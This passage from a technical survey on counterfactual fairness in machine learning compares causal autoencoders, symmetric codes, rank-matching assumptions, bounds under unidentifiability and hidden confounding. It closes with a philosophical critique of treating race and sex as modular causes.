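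Pfohl and colleagues trained this model on the records of 129,633 patients at Stanford's hospital and used it to generate counterfactual patients. They then trained predictors of in-hospital death and stays of at least seven days, penalizing differences between the predictions for a real patient and their counterfactual. The penalty applied only when the two had the same outcome, so the criterion is an individual version of equalized odds. Without the penalty, changing a black patient's race in the model lowered the predicted probability of a long stay on average, even though the outcome was the same. A moderate penalty removed most of this difference.

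The drop in predictive performance depended on the outcome. With race and ethnicity as A, the AUC for long stays fell from 0.851 to about 0.844, but the AUC for deaths fell from 0.893 to 0.80 under the strongest penalties. Pfohl and colleagues warn that these predictors are fair only according to the learned model and could still be unfair in reality.

The modified CEVAE's counterfactuals also wrongly change features that are correlated with the sensitive attribute but not caused by it. In the admissions example, 80% of group 0 and 20% of group 1 were born in region 1, although group does not cause region. Z has the same distribution in both groups, so switching everyone in group 1 to A = 0 makes the decoder give them group 0's mix of regions. To reach 80%, it has to change the birthplace of at least three-quarters of the group 1 applicants born in region 0.

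This also distorts the estimated effect of A on the label. In the example, 60% of group 0 and 40% of group 1 pass the first year, and the difference is entirely due to the regions. When Z is independent of A, only A can explain a difference between the groups, so a perfectly trained model would attribute all 20 percentage points to A.

*Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) still uses this approach in some of its robustness experiments. It trains a VAE that compresses each person's features into a single number, with an MMD penalty that makes the number independent of A.

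### DCEVAE's two latent variables

Kim and colleagues designed DCEVAE, the disentangled causal effect VAE, to remove the effects of A and leave other correlations alone. The user first sorts the features into descendants of A, written X_D here, and non-descendants, X_N. Each set gets its own latent code, Z_D or Z_N, and only Z_D has to be independent of A. Training maximises

E(log p(Y | A, Z_D, Z_N) + log p(X_D | A, Z_D) + log p(X_N | Z_N)) − KL(q(Z_D | A, X_D, Y) ‖ p(Z_D)) − KL(q(Z_N | A, X_N, Y) ‖ p(Z_N)) − β · TC.

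The decoder uses A to rebuild the descendants and the label, but not the non-descendants. The last term is

TC = KL(q(A, Z_N, Z_D) ‖ q(A, Z_N) · q(Z_D)).

TC is zero when Z_D is independent of the pair (A, Z_N). Correlation between A and Z_N does not increase TC, because they appear as a pair on both sides. A discriminator estimates TC as in FFVAE, except that the shuffling keeps each person's A and Z_N together.

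Suppose the applicant who scored 60 was born in region 0. A well-trained DCEVAE generates her counterfactual as follows.

1. Encode her score and other descendants into Z_D, and her region and other non-descendants into Z_N. Ideally, Z_D holds her ability of 70.
2. Change A from 1 to 0.
3. Decode the descendants and the label from the new A and the old codes. The score becomes 70. Her region keeps its recorded value.

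The three models give different answers for her, even if each learns its own graph perfectly and the latent code captures ability:

| Model | Counterfactual score | Counterfactual region |
|---|---|---|
| CEVAE | 60 | 0 |
| Modified CEVAE | 70 | usually 1 |
| DCEVAE | 70 | 0 |
| Equations of the example | 70 | 0 |

DCEVAE gives the right answer because its graph fits the example, but a small change to the example makes the answer wrong. Suppose the better schools in region 1 also add ten points to the test score, so that X = U − 10A + 10R. Group 1 now scores 16 points lower on average, ten because of the fault and six because fewer of its members come from region 1. DCEVAE generates the score from A and Z_D only, and Z_D is independent of A. If it reproduces each group's scores, it must attribute all 16 points to A and so overcorrect by six. Sorting the features correctly is therefore not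 enough when a non-descendant of A also influences a descendant.

To train a fair classifier, Kim and colleagues add a penalty on the difference in p(Y | A, Z_D, Z_N) between the two values of A. They then use the decoder to generate a dataset and train an ordinary classifier on it. At test time, this classifier receives each person's real A and X. These inputs still contain A and everything A caused, so the classifier's fairness depends entirely on the rule it learned from the generated data.

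### The "true" effects in the Adult data

Kim and colleagues tested how well each model estimates the effect of sex on income. The total effect is the change in the probability of earning more than $50,000 when one switches everyone from female to male. The counterfactual effect is the same change within a subgroup, and they measured it in four subgroups defined by race and native country. They also tested an ordinary conditional VAE, which receives the sensitive attribute A as an extra input, and CausalGAN, a generator that received a complete causal graph.

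| Model | Total effect | Error in counterfactual effects |
|---|---|---|
| "True" value | 0.194 | – |
| DCEVAE | 0.183 | 0.092 |
| CausalGAN | 0.196 | 0.137 |
| Conditional VAE | 0.151 | 0.152 |
| Modified CEVAE | 0.148 | 0.179 |
| CEVAE | 0.095 | 0.340 |

The paper describes the error as an average over the subgroups, but the figures fit a sum, so DCEVAE was off by about 2.3 percentage points per subgroup. Its advantage over the modified CEVAE is largely its stability. The modified model's error had a standard deviation of 0.119 across runs, compared with 0.007 for DCEVAE. Averaged over the runs, the modified model's estimated effects were closer than DCEVAE's to the "true" value in two of the four subgroups.

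No one in the Adult data appears with both sexes, so the "true" effects were not observed. Kim and colleagues took their effect measures from CFGAN, which generates fair synthetic data and requires a causal graph as input. *Achieving Causal Fairness through Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) introduced it. The "true" effects are what the real data imply if an assumed complete graph of the Adult features is right, apparently the graph that CausalGAN received. If that graph is wrong, the model with the smallest error may not be the one closest to the actual effects.

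The "true" total effect is also almost the same as the raw gap in the data, where about 30% of men and 11% of women have high incomes. This is expected from a graph in which sex has no causes and shares none with income. A model can therefore get the total effect right just by reproducing the gap, so an accurate total effect is little evidence that the model distinguishes descendants of sex from correlated non-descendants.

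Kim and colleagues tested that distinction more directly on CelebA photographs. They used the moustache label as A and treated the person's sex as a non-descendant, since giving someone a moustache does not change their sex. The conditional VAE often turned women into men when it added a moustache. According to a classifier, the person's sex matched the model's own reconstruction in 94% of DCEVAE's counterfactual images and 85% of the modified CEVAE's. However, only about half of either model's images had the intended moustache label.

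The inferred codes may not match the real background variables. *Towards Principled Causal Effect Estimation by Deep Identifiable Models* (2021) argues that it is unreasonable to expect CEVAE to recover a hidden confounder from simple proxies.

### Building a graph of concepts into the code

Xu and colleagues' CF-VAE uses a different kind of causal knowledge. The user groups the features into concepts, such as intelligence and career, and draws arrows between the concepts. Xu and colleagues argue that experts will agree on such a graph more easily than on one with an arrow for every pair of related features.

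The encoder produces one coordinate per concept, and a total correlation penalty pushes these coordinates towards independence. A matrix C, which holds the weights of the arrows, then mixes them:

Z′_X = (I − Cᵀ)⁻¹ Z_X,

where I is the identity matrix. With one arrow of weight 1 from intelligence to career, the intelligence coordinate stays the same and the career coordinate becomes the sum of the two. Later predictors use Z′_X. For Adult, Xu and colleagues used three concepts and set every weight to 1.

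The mixing cannot remove A from the code, because a predictor can undo it by multiplying Z′_X by I − Cᵀ. Z′_X therefore contains exactly the same information as Z_X. A separate loss term makes Z′_X perpendicular to the part of the code that represents A, but this does not make the two independent, as with the orthogonal codes of Sarhan and colleagues. The decoder also has to rebuild X from Z′_X without receiving A, so the code must include the penalty to rebuild the test score, as in CEVAE. The proof that CF-VAE is counterfactually fair assumes perfect learning and does not cover this problem.

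On Adult, a logistic regression on CF-VAE's code was 80.1% accurate, compared with 78.5% for FFVAE's code and 80.2% for all the original features. To test fairness, Xu and colleagues flipped the recorded sensitive attributes and left the other features unchanged. This changed 3.1% of the predictions for CF-VAE and 6.2% for FFVAE. But when the test changes a woman's recorded sex, her occupation, marital status and working hours stay the same, even though the sensitive attributes may have affected all of them. A predictor that ignored the columns for A would get a perfect score, so the test cannot detect the influence of A's descendants.

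In an ablation on synthetic data, adding the causal structure reduced the error of a linear regression from 0.125 to 0.109. This gives the structure further support, but Xu and colleagues added the total correlation penalty at the same step, so either change could have caused the improvement.

### Combining real and counterfactual features

Once a model can generate counterfactuals, a designer can use them to train or construct a representation. *Learning for Counterfactual Fairness from Observational Data* (2023) encodes each person's features and their generated counterfactual, then penalises the distance between the two representations. The penalty reduces this distance but may not eliminate it.

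Zuo, Khalili and Zhang (2023), in *Counterfactually Fair Representation*, make the codes equal by construction:

1. Infer the background variables U from the person's X and A.
2. Use the causal model to compute the person's features under every other value of A.
3. Combine the real and counterfactual features with a symmetric function, meaning one whose result does not depend on the order of its inputs. The average is an example.
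4. Use the result, together with U, as the code.

The applicant from group 1 has a real score of 60 and a counterfactual score of 70, which average 65. Had she belonged to group 0, her real score would have been 70 and her counterfactual score 60, which still average 65. Her ability is 70 in both cases, so the whole code is the same. Zuo and colleagues prove that any predictor trained on such a code is counterfactually fair, so training needs no fairness penalty. The method requires the causal model and the value of A for every new person.

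The average adds no information here, because it always equals U − 5. The same is true whenever the causal model reproduces X exactly, because the real and counterfactual features are then both functions of U, and so is any symmetric combination of them. In practice, averaging helps because the model makes errors. A VAE's estimate of U misses some details of X, and averaging in the real features restores some of them. But A has already affected the real features, so the restored details can carry its influence, and the proof no longer applies exactly.

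The results in the next table fit this explanation. They come from logistic regressions on Adult, with sex as A and a VAE as the causal model. "Average change" is the average difference between the predictions for a person and for their generated counterfactual.

| Features used | Accuracy | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| All features, no fairness constraint | 81.4% | 0.234 |
| Symmetric code | 79.5% | 0.013 |
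| Background variables and non-descendants only | 76.0% | 0 |

The last predictor is fair but nearly useless, because its 76% accuracy is about the same as predicting a low income for everyone. The symmetric code recovers a good part of the lost accuracy, and its average change is small but not zero. With DCEVAE as the causal model, the gain in accuracy was much smaller, from 78.6% to 79.3%.

On the law school data, with DCEVAE as the causal model, the symmetric code reduced the average change in predicted grades only from 0.134 to 0.108. A predictor trained with a simple penalty on that change reached 0.099. The theorem guarantees perfect fairness when the causal model is known, but the result can fall well short of that when the model is learned, as it was here.

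### Deciding which effects are acceptable

All of these methods treat every effect of A as unfair, which may be too strict. Graduate admissions at Berkeley are the standard example. The university rejected women more often than men because women applied more often to departments with low admission rates. An applicant's sex affected the decision through her choice of department, which many people think a university may fairly take into account.

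In a hypothetical university with two departments, one admits 60% of its applicants and the other admits 20%, and both treat men and women alike. Three-quarters of the men apply to the first department and three-quarters of the women apply to the second, so the university admits 50% of men and 30% of women. Counterfactual fairness compares the decision a woman received with the one she would have received if she had been a man. A woman rejected by the second department might have applied to the first as a man, so the criterion can count her rejection as unfair even though neither department discriminated.

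Path-specific fairness allows some of A's effects and forbids others. Pfohl and colleagues describe the criteria proposed by Kilbertus and colleagues (2017) and Chiappa (2019) as relaxations of counterfactual fairness that apply only along chosen paths in the causal graph. In Chiappa's version, as Zuo and colleagues explain it, one picks a baseline value of A, such as male, and uses it along the unfair paths while keeping the person's real value along the others. If the second department also marked women down at interview, this method would recompute a woman's interview mark as if she were a man but leave her choice of department unchanged.

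The data do not determine which causal paths are fair. Suppose schools had discouraged girls from taking the mathematics that the first department requires. A college could say that it is not responsible for this, while a government trying to reduce inequality might count the same path as unfair. The two could agree on the whole causal graph and still want the representation to keep different features.

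Zuo and colleagues adapt the symmetric code to this choice. They keep the features that lie on no unfair path at their real values, recompute the others for a different A, and average only those others. On Adult, they removed first the type of employer and then education from the unfair paths, so that the predictor could use them as recorded. Accuracy rose by less than 0.1 percentage points in each case. Education may have helped so little because the averaged features already contained most of what it could add.

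A designer can also make the choice without drawing the full graph. In *Interventional Fairness*, Salimi, Rodriguez and colleagues (2019) start from a list of admissible variables, through which A is allowed to influence the decision. They prove that a classifier is fair given this list under certain conditions, and they repair the training data to meet those conditions.

### How much of the graph each method assumes

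Recent methods vary in how much causal knowledge they need. *Causal Manifold Fairness* (Rathore, 2026) assumes an invertible causal model that can produce each person's counterfactual. Rathore is concerned that A may stretch or bend the data as well as shift it. For example, one extra point of ability might add one point to the test score in group 0 but 1.5 points in group 1.

To measure this, Rathore uses the decoder's Jacobian J, the matrix of its first derivatives, which shows how the output moves when one changes the code slightly. The matrix

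G(z) = JᵀJ

gives the local stretching, and the second derivatives give the bending. The loss aligns the codes of each person and their counterfactual, and also penalises differences in stretching and bending between the two.

The only test uses a synthetic spiral that is 1.5 times as wide in one group as in the other. Compared with a standard autoencoder, the method reduced the stretching error from 16.39 to 0.018 and the bending error from 4.32 to 0.046. The second reduction is about 94-fold, although Rathore describes both as roughly thousandfold. Label accuracy fell only from 1.000 to 0.995, but the error in reconstructing X rose from 0.070 to 0.754.

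The new geometric penalties may be largely redundant once the codes are aligned. The decoder receives only the code, so if a person and their counterfactual have the same code, the decoder's stretching and bending are the same for both. Matching codes also explain the rise in reconstruction error, because the decoder cannot produce two different inputs from one code. Rathore did not test a version that only aligned the codes, which would show whether the geometric penalties add anything.

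Other methods use a coarser causal graph. *Consistent End-to-End Estimation for Counterfactual Fairness* (2023) builds on the Standard Fairness Model, which separates the features that A may affect from those that only vary with it, and does not specify the arrows within each set. *FairPFN* (2025) describes this as a looser requirement than a complete causal model. The 2023 paper argues that earlier neural methods based on latent variables do not guarantee counterfactual fairness, and it trains a generative adversarial network to produce counterfactual values of A's descendants directly.

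| Method | Causal knowledge it assumes |
|---|---|
| CEVAE | A fixed graph in which A affects only the label |
| Modified CEVAE | A fixed graph in which A may affect every feature |
| DCEVAE | A list of the features that A causes |
| CF-VAE | The arrows between concepts |
| Consistent End-to-End Estimation | The grouping of the Standard Fairness Model |
| Interventional Fairness | A list of admissible variables |
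| Symmetric code | A full causal model, or a VAE trained on an assumed graph |
| Path-dependent symmetric code | The same, plus a list of unfair paths |
| Causal Manifold Fairness | A causal model that produces each person's counterfactual |

The two versions of CEVAE require nothing from the user because their designers have already fixed the graph. This does not make their assumptions weaker than those of methods that require more, and in the admissions example both graphs are wrong.

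Mistakes in the graph can reverse the result of a fairness audit. Valério, Zerva and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, note that ten variables allow about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ causal graphs, far too many to consider by hand. Algorithms can search for graphs that fit the data, but often several fit equally well and differ in the direction of some arrows. Valério and colleagues therefore run such an algorithm on many resampled copies of the data and repeat the audit with every graph it finds.

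In one experiment, they generated data with a binary A and two features, then trained a logistic regression on the features. They measured the share of rejected people whom the classifier would have accepted if A had been 1 instead of 0. The answer depended on what they told the search algorithm:

| Assumption about the graph | Share accepted after changing A | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 0–60% |
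| A comes before both features | 58% | 50–67% |
| A does not directly cause the first feature | 0.4% | 0–7% |

Every row uses the same data and classifier, yet the last two audits give narrow intervals and opposite verdicts. A narrow interval therefore shows only that the graphs satisfying an audit's assumptions give similar results, not that the assumptions are right.

The verdict on Adult also changed when Valério and colleagues restricted the order of variables in the causal graph. They trained three classifiers to predict income without the column for sex. Without restrictions on the graph, the audit suggested no discrimination, but with high uncertainty. When they required sex, age, race and native country to come before education, work and marital status, the audit found with high confidence that the classifiers treated women unfairly. The researchers had to supply this ordering, though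 it is easy to defend because a person's occupation does not determine their sex.

A designer often knows only restrictions of this kind. Valério and colleagues describe a 2022 method for graphs in which the direction of some arrows is unknown. It selects features that are not descendants of A and are therefore safe to use. This protects against errors about the unknown arrows, but it again discards the descendants and the information they contain about the person.

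## Why data cannot show the true counterfactual

Even the right causal graph does not tell a designer what a particular person's features would have been if the sensitive attribute A had been different. To teach an encoder f to ignore A and everything A caused, the ideal training data would list each person twice: once with their real features X, and once with the features X′ they would have had under another value A′. Training could then penalise

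‖f(X, A) − f(X′, A′)‖²,

and pairs held back from training would show whether the finished code was fair. But each applicant takes the admissions test as a member of one group, so nobody ever observes X′. A hospital that lacks diagnoses for some of its X-rays can pay doctors to supply them. Nobody can supply X′ at any price, which is why the causal autoencoders in the last section had to generate it themselves.

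### Two models that no data can tell apart

Collecting data on more people does not help, and a small example proves it. Let A and U be independent fair coins, and consider two models:

- Model 1: X = U
- Model 2: X = U XOR A

XOR gives 1 when its two inputs differ and 0 when they are the same. Suppose X = 1 means that an applicant passes an interview, and U records which of two examiners she happened to get. In model 1, one examiner passes everyone and the other fails everyone. In model 2, one examiner passes only group 0 and the other passes only group 1.

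Half of each group passes in both models, so each of the four combinations of A and X has a probability of 1/4. Any dataset that records A and X, however large, is therefore equally likely under either model. Even an experiment that could set A to 0 or 1 for randomly chosen applicants would not distinguish the models, because both predict a pass rate of one half for each value of A.

If an applicant with A = 0 passed, we can follow the usual three steps to find out what would have happened if she had belonged to group 1.

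| Step | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Abduction | U = 1 | U = 1 |
| Action | A = 1 | A = 1 |
| Prediction | X = 1, she passes | X = 1 XOR 1 = 0, she fails |

The other three combinations work the same way. Changing A changes nobody's result in model 1 and everybody's in model 2, so the code Z = X is counterfactually fair in model 1 and unfair to every applicant in model 2. The code Z = X XOR A is unfair to every applicant in model 1 and counterfactually fair in model 2. Both codes are independent of A in both models, so a penalty on dependence between Z and A is zero in all four cases.

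A cautious designer might look for a code that is fair in both models, but such a code carries no information. Fairness in Model 1 requires the same code for people with the same X and different A, and fairness in Model 2 requires the same code for people who differ in both. Together, these conditions force all four combinations of X and A to share one code.

The truth could also be a mix of the two models. If a share t of applicants follow model 2 and the rest follow model 1, the data look the same for every t, so they cannot show what share of the results depends on group. It could be anything from none to all.

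Averages over a whole group are easier to find. For a binary A, everyone in the population belongs either to group a or to the other group a′, so

P(Y(a) = 1) = P(Y = 1 | A = a) P(A = a) + P(Y(a) = 1 | A = a′) P(A = a′).

*Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* (2023) uses this identity to calculate the last conditional probability, the only one that involves a counterfactual, from the other quantities. In the interview example, this probability is 50% under both models, meaning that half of the people in group 0 would pass if they belonged to group 1. The data don't show whether they are the same people who pass now.

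Someone who recorded the examiners could distinguish the two models. But U stands for everything about a person that nobody recorded, and the rest of U would still be missing from the data.

### What a perfect fit leaves open in a causal autoencoder

Kim and colleagues prove that DCEVAE gives the right counterfactual effects if it recovers the joint distribution of A, the features, the label and the latent codes. But the data do not include the latent codes, so even a perfect fit to the data is not enough to meet this condition.

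For example, suppose ability has a Gaussian distribution with mean 70 and standard deviation 10, and write it as 70 + 10ε, where ε is a standard Gaussian. The faulty test takes ten points from group 1. A decoder that receives the group and a one-number code ε could learn either of these rules:

| | Score in group 0 | Score in group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder 1 | 70 + 10ε | 60 + 10ε |
| Decoder 2 | 70 + 10ε | 60 − 10ε |

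An applicant from group 1 who scored 50 has a code of −1 and a counterfactual score of 60 with decoder 1, but a code of +1 and a counterfactual score of 80 with decoder 2. DCEVAE's encoder receives A, so it can learn to produce either code.

Training cannot distinguish the right decoder from the wrong one. Both reconstruct every score, and in both cases the code has a standard Gaussian distribution in each group, so the reconstruction term, the distance from the prior and the penalty for dependence on A are the same. Also training the model to predict the label does not help, because the network that predicts Y can also reverse the code for group 1. With several latent coordinates, the decoder could rotate the code in one group but not the other, which is the same ambiguity that affects unsupervised factors.

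A network that shares most of its weights between the groups may well learn decoder 1 more easily, but that would be due to its architecture, and nothing in the data would show that decoder 1 was correct. DCEVAE's estimates varied little between training runs, but repeated runs can produce the same wrong answer if the architecture makes that answer easier to learn each time.

### Assumptions that match people by rank

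A designer has to restrict the equations to get a single counterfactual. The most common restriction is additive noise, where each feature is a function of its recorded causes plus an independent error. The designer subtracts the function's value from the person's observed feature to get the error, then adds the same error to the function's value under the new value of the sensitive attribute A.

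Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Through the Lens of Structural Causal Models*, give an example with gender G (1 for men, 0 for women), education E and income I on arbitrary scales:

E = G + U_E and I = G + 2E + U_I.

A man with E = 1 and I = 1 has U_E = 0 and U_I = −2. As a woman, he would have E = 0 and I = −2, so his income would fall by three units, one directly and two through education. In a second model, gender affects neither variable, so both would stay at 1. These two models imply different data, unlike the two interview models, because education and income differ between men and women only in the first. A large enough sample could therefore rule one out.

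Additive noise is a strong assumption. If A is the only recorded cause of the score, it implies that the scores in the two groups have the same spread and differ only by a shift. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning*, assume less. Each feature depends on its recorded causes and one background number ε, and it must strictly increase with ε whatever the values of those causes. This allows A to stretch the scores as well as shift them:

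X = m(A) + σ(A)ε, with σ(A) > 0.

It also allows X = h(m(A) + ε) for any strictly increasing function h.

Under this assumption, people keep their rank. If ε has the same distribution in both groups and a higher ε always means a higher X, then a person at the 84th percentile of ε is at the 84th percentile of X in whichever group they belong to. With F_a(x) as the share of group a that has a value of at most x, the counterfactual is

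X′ = F_{a′}⁻¹(F_a(X)).

Suppose scores are Gaussian in each group, with a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 10 in group 0, and a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 5 in group 1. An applicant from group 1 who scored 65 is one standard deviation above her group's mean, at the 84th percentile. The score at that percentile in group 0 is 80. A model that only added the difference in means would give 75.

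When a feature has other causes, the method compares people with the same values of those causes. It processes features in causal order, so it can use the counterfactual values of earlier features to compute those of later ones.

Rank matching rules out decoder 2, which reverses the order of group 1, and the second interview model, where U = 1 helps group 0 and harms group 1. Zhang and colleagues consider the assumption plausible when ε is the pain a patient feels and X is the pain they report, because more pain should mean a higher report in every group. They consider it less plausible when a background factor has opposite effects in different groups. They suggest that researchers could test the assumption statistically if they can interpret and estimate ε, but the estimate may need further modelling assumptions.

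A single number may also be too simple a description of a person's background. Suppose the score is U + N in group 0 and 0.8U + N in group 1, where U is ability and N is luck, so the test undervalues group 1's ability but not its luck. In group 1, a person with an ability of 75 and no luck scores 60, and so does a person with an ability of 80 and four points of bad luck. They have the same rank within group 1, but in group 0 the first would score 75 and the second 76.

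The approach is hardest to apply to data such as images because pixels have no natural causal order and an image as a whole has no rank.

Zhang and colleagues tested rank matching on records of 207 patients in PowerED, a 12-week programme to reduce opioid misuse. Each week, an algorithm assigned each patient a short automated call, a longer automated call or a call from a counsellor. Hispanic Americans often report fewer pain conditions, possibly for cultural reasons, so an algorithm that relies on reported pain could give them fewer calls from counsellors. The fair algorithm uses each patient's estimated pain scores under every value of the sensitive attribute A, so its input is the same whichever group the patient belongs to.

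The next table shows the share of decisions that changed when Zhang and colleagues changed A, which was a different attribute in each column.

| Program | Education | Ethnicity | Sex | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses A directly | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.66 | 0.35 |
| Omits A | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Assumes additive noise | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Matches ranks | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

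Rank matching did best for education and ethnicity, but for sex it did slightly worse than omitting A. The comparison favours rank matching because Zhang and colleagues also used it to estimate the counterfactuals for the test, as they acknowledge. The study also gives little evidence of how much fairness lowers a program's value, because every program, including one that chose calls at random, had an estimated value between 56.9 and 57.5.

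Their simulations are stronger evidence that the method works when its assumption holds, because they knew the true counterfactuals in them. When the noise preserved ranks but was not additive, rank matching was fairer than every alternative except choosing at random, and it became fairer as the sample grew.

### Bounds when ranks may change

A designer who doesn't assume that people keep their rank can find the range of answers that fit the data. Suppose 60% of group 0 and 40% of group 1 pass an interview, and no hidden cause affects both group and result. Each applicant would pass in both groups, in neither, only in group 0, or only in group 1. Let b be the share who would pass only in group 0 and c the share who would pass only in group 1. The pass rates imply that b − c = 0.2, so b is at least 0.2, and it can't exceed 0.6, the pass rate in group 0.

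Someone in group 0 who passed would therefore have failed in group 1 with a probability between one-third (0.2/0.6) and 1 (0.6/0.6). If we assume that nobody would pass only in group 1, then c = 0 and the probability is exactly one-third. This assumption is the yes-or-no version of assuming that group membership doesn't change the order of applicants.

*PC-Fairness* (2019) generalises this calculation. It represents people's types with response-function variables, then searches for the largest and smallest effects that fit the data, either along all causal paths or only along chosen ones. If only one effect size is possible, the two limits are equal.

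Wu, Zhang and Wu (2019), in *Counterfactual Fairness: Unidentification, Bound and Algorithm*, work out when bounds are necessary. They assume that the designer knows the causal graph and that there are no hidden common causes. A person's profile is the set of features taken as known about them. The paper proves that the counterfactual prediction is unidentifiable exactly when the profile includes a descendant of the sensitive attribute A that influences the prediction. Kusner and colleagues' definition of counterfactual fairness uses a profile of all the recorded features. A designer who builds a predictor from descendants of A therefore generally cannot confirm from the graph and the data that it is counterfactually fair.

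The bounds are simple when the profile contains every feature. As before, write X_N for the non-descendants of A and X_D for the descendants. For a person in group a with X_N = n and X_D = d,

min over d′ of P(Ŷ = 1 | a′, n, d′) ≤ P(Ŷ(a′) = 1 | a, n, d) ≤ max over d′ of P(Ŷ = 1 | a′, n, d′).

The non-descendants keep their real values, and the descendants could take any value. If the profile leaves out some features, one averages over them.

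For an admissions rule that requires a score of at least 65, these bounds are 0 and 1, so they rule out nothing. They are narrow only if the prediction depends little on A's descendants. They can also be wider than necessary because they ignore how common each value of X_D is. In the interview example, they allow the applicant who passed in group 0 any probability of passing in group 1, although the pass rates imply that it is at most two-thirds.

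Wu, Zhang and Wu tested the bounds on 100,000 synthetic people generated from a known causal model, so they could compute the true effects. The next table shows how much the probability of a positive decision would have changed if a person from the disadvantaged group had belonged to the other group.

| Profile | Lower bound | True effect | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.105 | 0.328 | 0.399 |
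| 2 | 0.177 | 0.467 | 0.471 |
| 3 | −0.082 | −0.038 | 0.147 |
| 4 | 0.145 | 0.145 | 0.374 |

All four true effects fall within the bounds. With a tolerance of 0.05, the bounds correctly show that decisions are unfair for profiles 1, 2 and 4. For profile 3 the true effect is within the tolerance, but the bounds are too wide to establish this.

They also used the bounds to make classifiers fair. Their method randomly changes some of a classifier's decisions, with probabilities chosen to keep both bounds within the tolerance while losing as little accuracy as possible. Finding these probabilities is a linear programming problem, a standard kind of optimisation. The next table gives the accuracy of logistic regression on test data.

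| Method | Synthetic data | Adult |
|---|---|---|
| No fairness constraint | 60.4% | 77.2% |
| Non-descendants only | 56.6% | 66.9% |
| Errors from an additive-noise model | 59.7% | 73.9% |
| Bounds | 62.5% | 69.5% |

The additive-noise method was more accurate than the bounds on Adult, but it was not fair. In the synthetic data, where its assumption was false, changing A reversed its decision for everyone with one of the four profiles. On the same data, the bounds kept the true effect of A below 0.05 for every profile. They also improved accuracy, probably because the adjusted decisions could follow patterns that logistic regression missed.

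On Adult, the guarantee lowered accuracy by nearly eight percentage points, to only 2.5 points above using non-descendants alone. In the usual version of that dataset, always predicting a low income is perfectly fair and right about 76% of the time. Unless Wu, Zhang and Wu's version has a different mix of incomes, neither fair method was useful.

Later work allows for more than one possible graph. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* first finds all the graphs that fit the data, then removes those that contradict expert knowledge. For each remaining graph, it draws many possible distributions of the background variables and calculates the effect of interest, which gives an interval of plausible values. The method assumes no particular form for the equations, but it works only with categorical data, where a background variable needs only finitely many states,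 like the four types of interview applicant.

The paper applies the method to COMPAS scores, which predict reoffending. It finds that African-American defendants receive higher scores through what it calls a spurious effect, a difference that comes from common causes of race and the score, such as birthplace. Under the rule that a protected attribute includes its own causes, this difference could count as an effect of race.

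### Hidden common causes

Rank matching and the bounds of Wu, Zhang and Wu assume that no hidden factor affects both A and the features. Suppose again that the better schools in region 1 also raise test scores, but that nobody recorded where applicants were born. An additive model then attributes the whole 16-point difference in average scores to group, as DCEVAE did in the earlier example, and gives the applicant who scored 60 a counterfactual score of 76 instead of 70. Rank matching also fails, because the background variables no longer have the same distribution in both groups.

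Researchers can't tell from the data how strong such a hidden factor is. They therefore use sensitivity analysis, in which they assume a strength, calculate the consequences and repeat this for other strengths. *Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* uses this approach to derive upper and lower bounds on direct, indirect and spurious effects.

Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, study hidden factors that affect several features at once. They measure the harm as follows:

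1. Fit an additive model with independent errors, and train a predictor that uses only the estimated errors.
2. Assume that the errors of two features have a correlation p, and refit the model.
3. Use the second model to compute each person's counterfactual features.
4. Estimate the errors for those features with the first model, and record the squared change in the prediction.

With more than two features, an optimiser searches for the most harmful set of correlations within a chosen limit on their strength. Experts then judge whether correlations that strong are plausible.

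Kilbertus and colleagues tried this on the law school data and on a 2014 survey of staff in Britain's National Health Service, with race as A in both. Their fair predictor had a lower unfairness score than ordinary predictors at every correlation they tested. But the fair predictor's score measures how much its own predictions change when A changes, while the ordinary predictors' scores measure how far their predictions are from the fair predictor's.

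The experiments may also provide little evidence about hidden factors, because correlated errors do not always cause unfairness. For an example where they do, suppose that belonging to group 1 lowers an applicant's school grade by ten points, and each grade point adds half a point to the test score. A hidden factor such as private tutoring raises both, so a regression estimates that each grade point adds 0.8 points to the test score. Moving an applicant from group 1 to group 0 raises her grade by ten points and her test score by five, but the regression predicts a rise of eight. Her estimated error therefore falls by three points, and a predictor that uses it is unfair.

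This happens only if the fitted model has no arrow from group to the test. If it has one, the regression adds a term for group that offsets the three points, and the estimated error stays the same. Both models in Kilbertus et al. have an arrow from A to every feature, so correlated errors should do little harm apart from side effects of regularisation. In the law school data, unfairness rose sharply at low correlations, then stayed fairly level until about 0.9, where it rose again. Kilbertus et al. suspect that the first rise comes from a slightly wrong model and the second from numerical instability. A hidden factor that affects A itself, such as birth region in the test example, is a more serious threat.

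### Whether "the same person of another race" makes sense

So far we have assumed that the true counterfactual exists, even if no data can show it. In *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) argue that this assumption is wrong for attributes such as race and sex. They criticize modularity, the assumption that one causal mechanism in a model can be changed without changing the others.

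Hu and Kohler-Hausmann begin with the example of a causal graph that has an arrow from being Catholic to attending Sunday Mass. If the graph's mechanisms are modular, all Catholics could switch to Saturday services at a synagogue, and being Catholic would still mean the same thing and have the same other effects. They consider this absurd, because Mass is part of what makes Catholicism the religion it is, as hydrogen is part of what makes something water. They call this relation constitutive rather than causal, since a cause comes before its effect and exists separately from it.

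Hu and Kohler-Hausmann make the same argument about sex in the Berkeley admissions data. Judea Pearl's graph of that case has an arrow from sex to choice of department. They argue that expectations about which subjects suit men and women are part of what sex means as a social status, so a model that removes those expectations and keeps "sex" unchanged no longer represents sex as it exists in our society.

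Pearl answers earlier critics of modularity that an intervention can be well defined even if nobody can carry it out. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that practical difficulty is not the problem. Taking a hydrogen atom from a water molecule leaves a hydroxide ion, which has different effects, so one can't go on calculating as if it were water.

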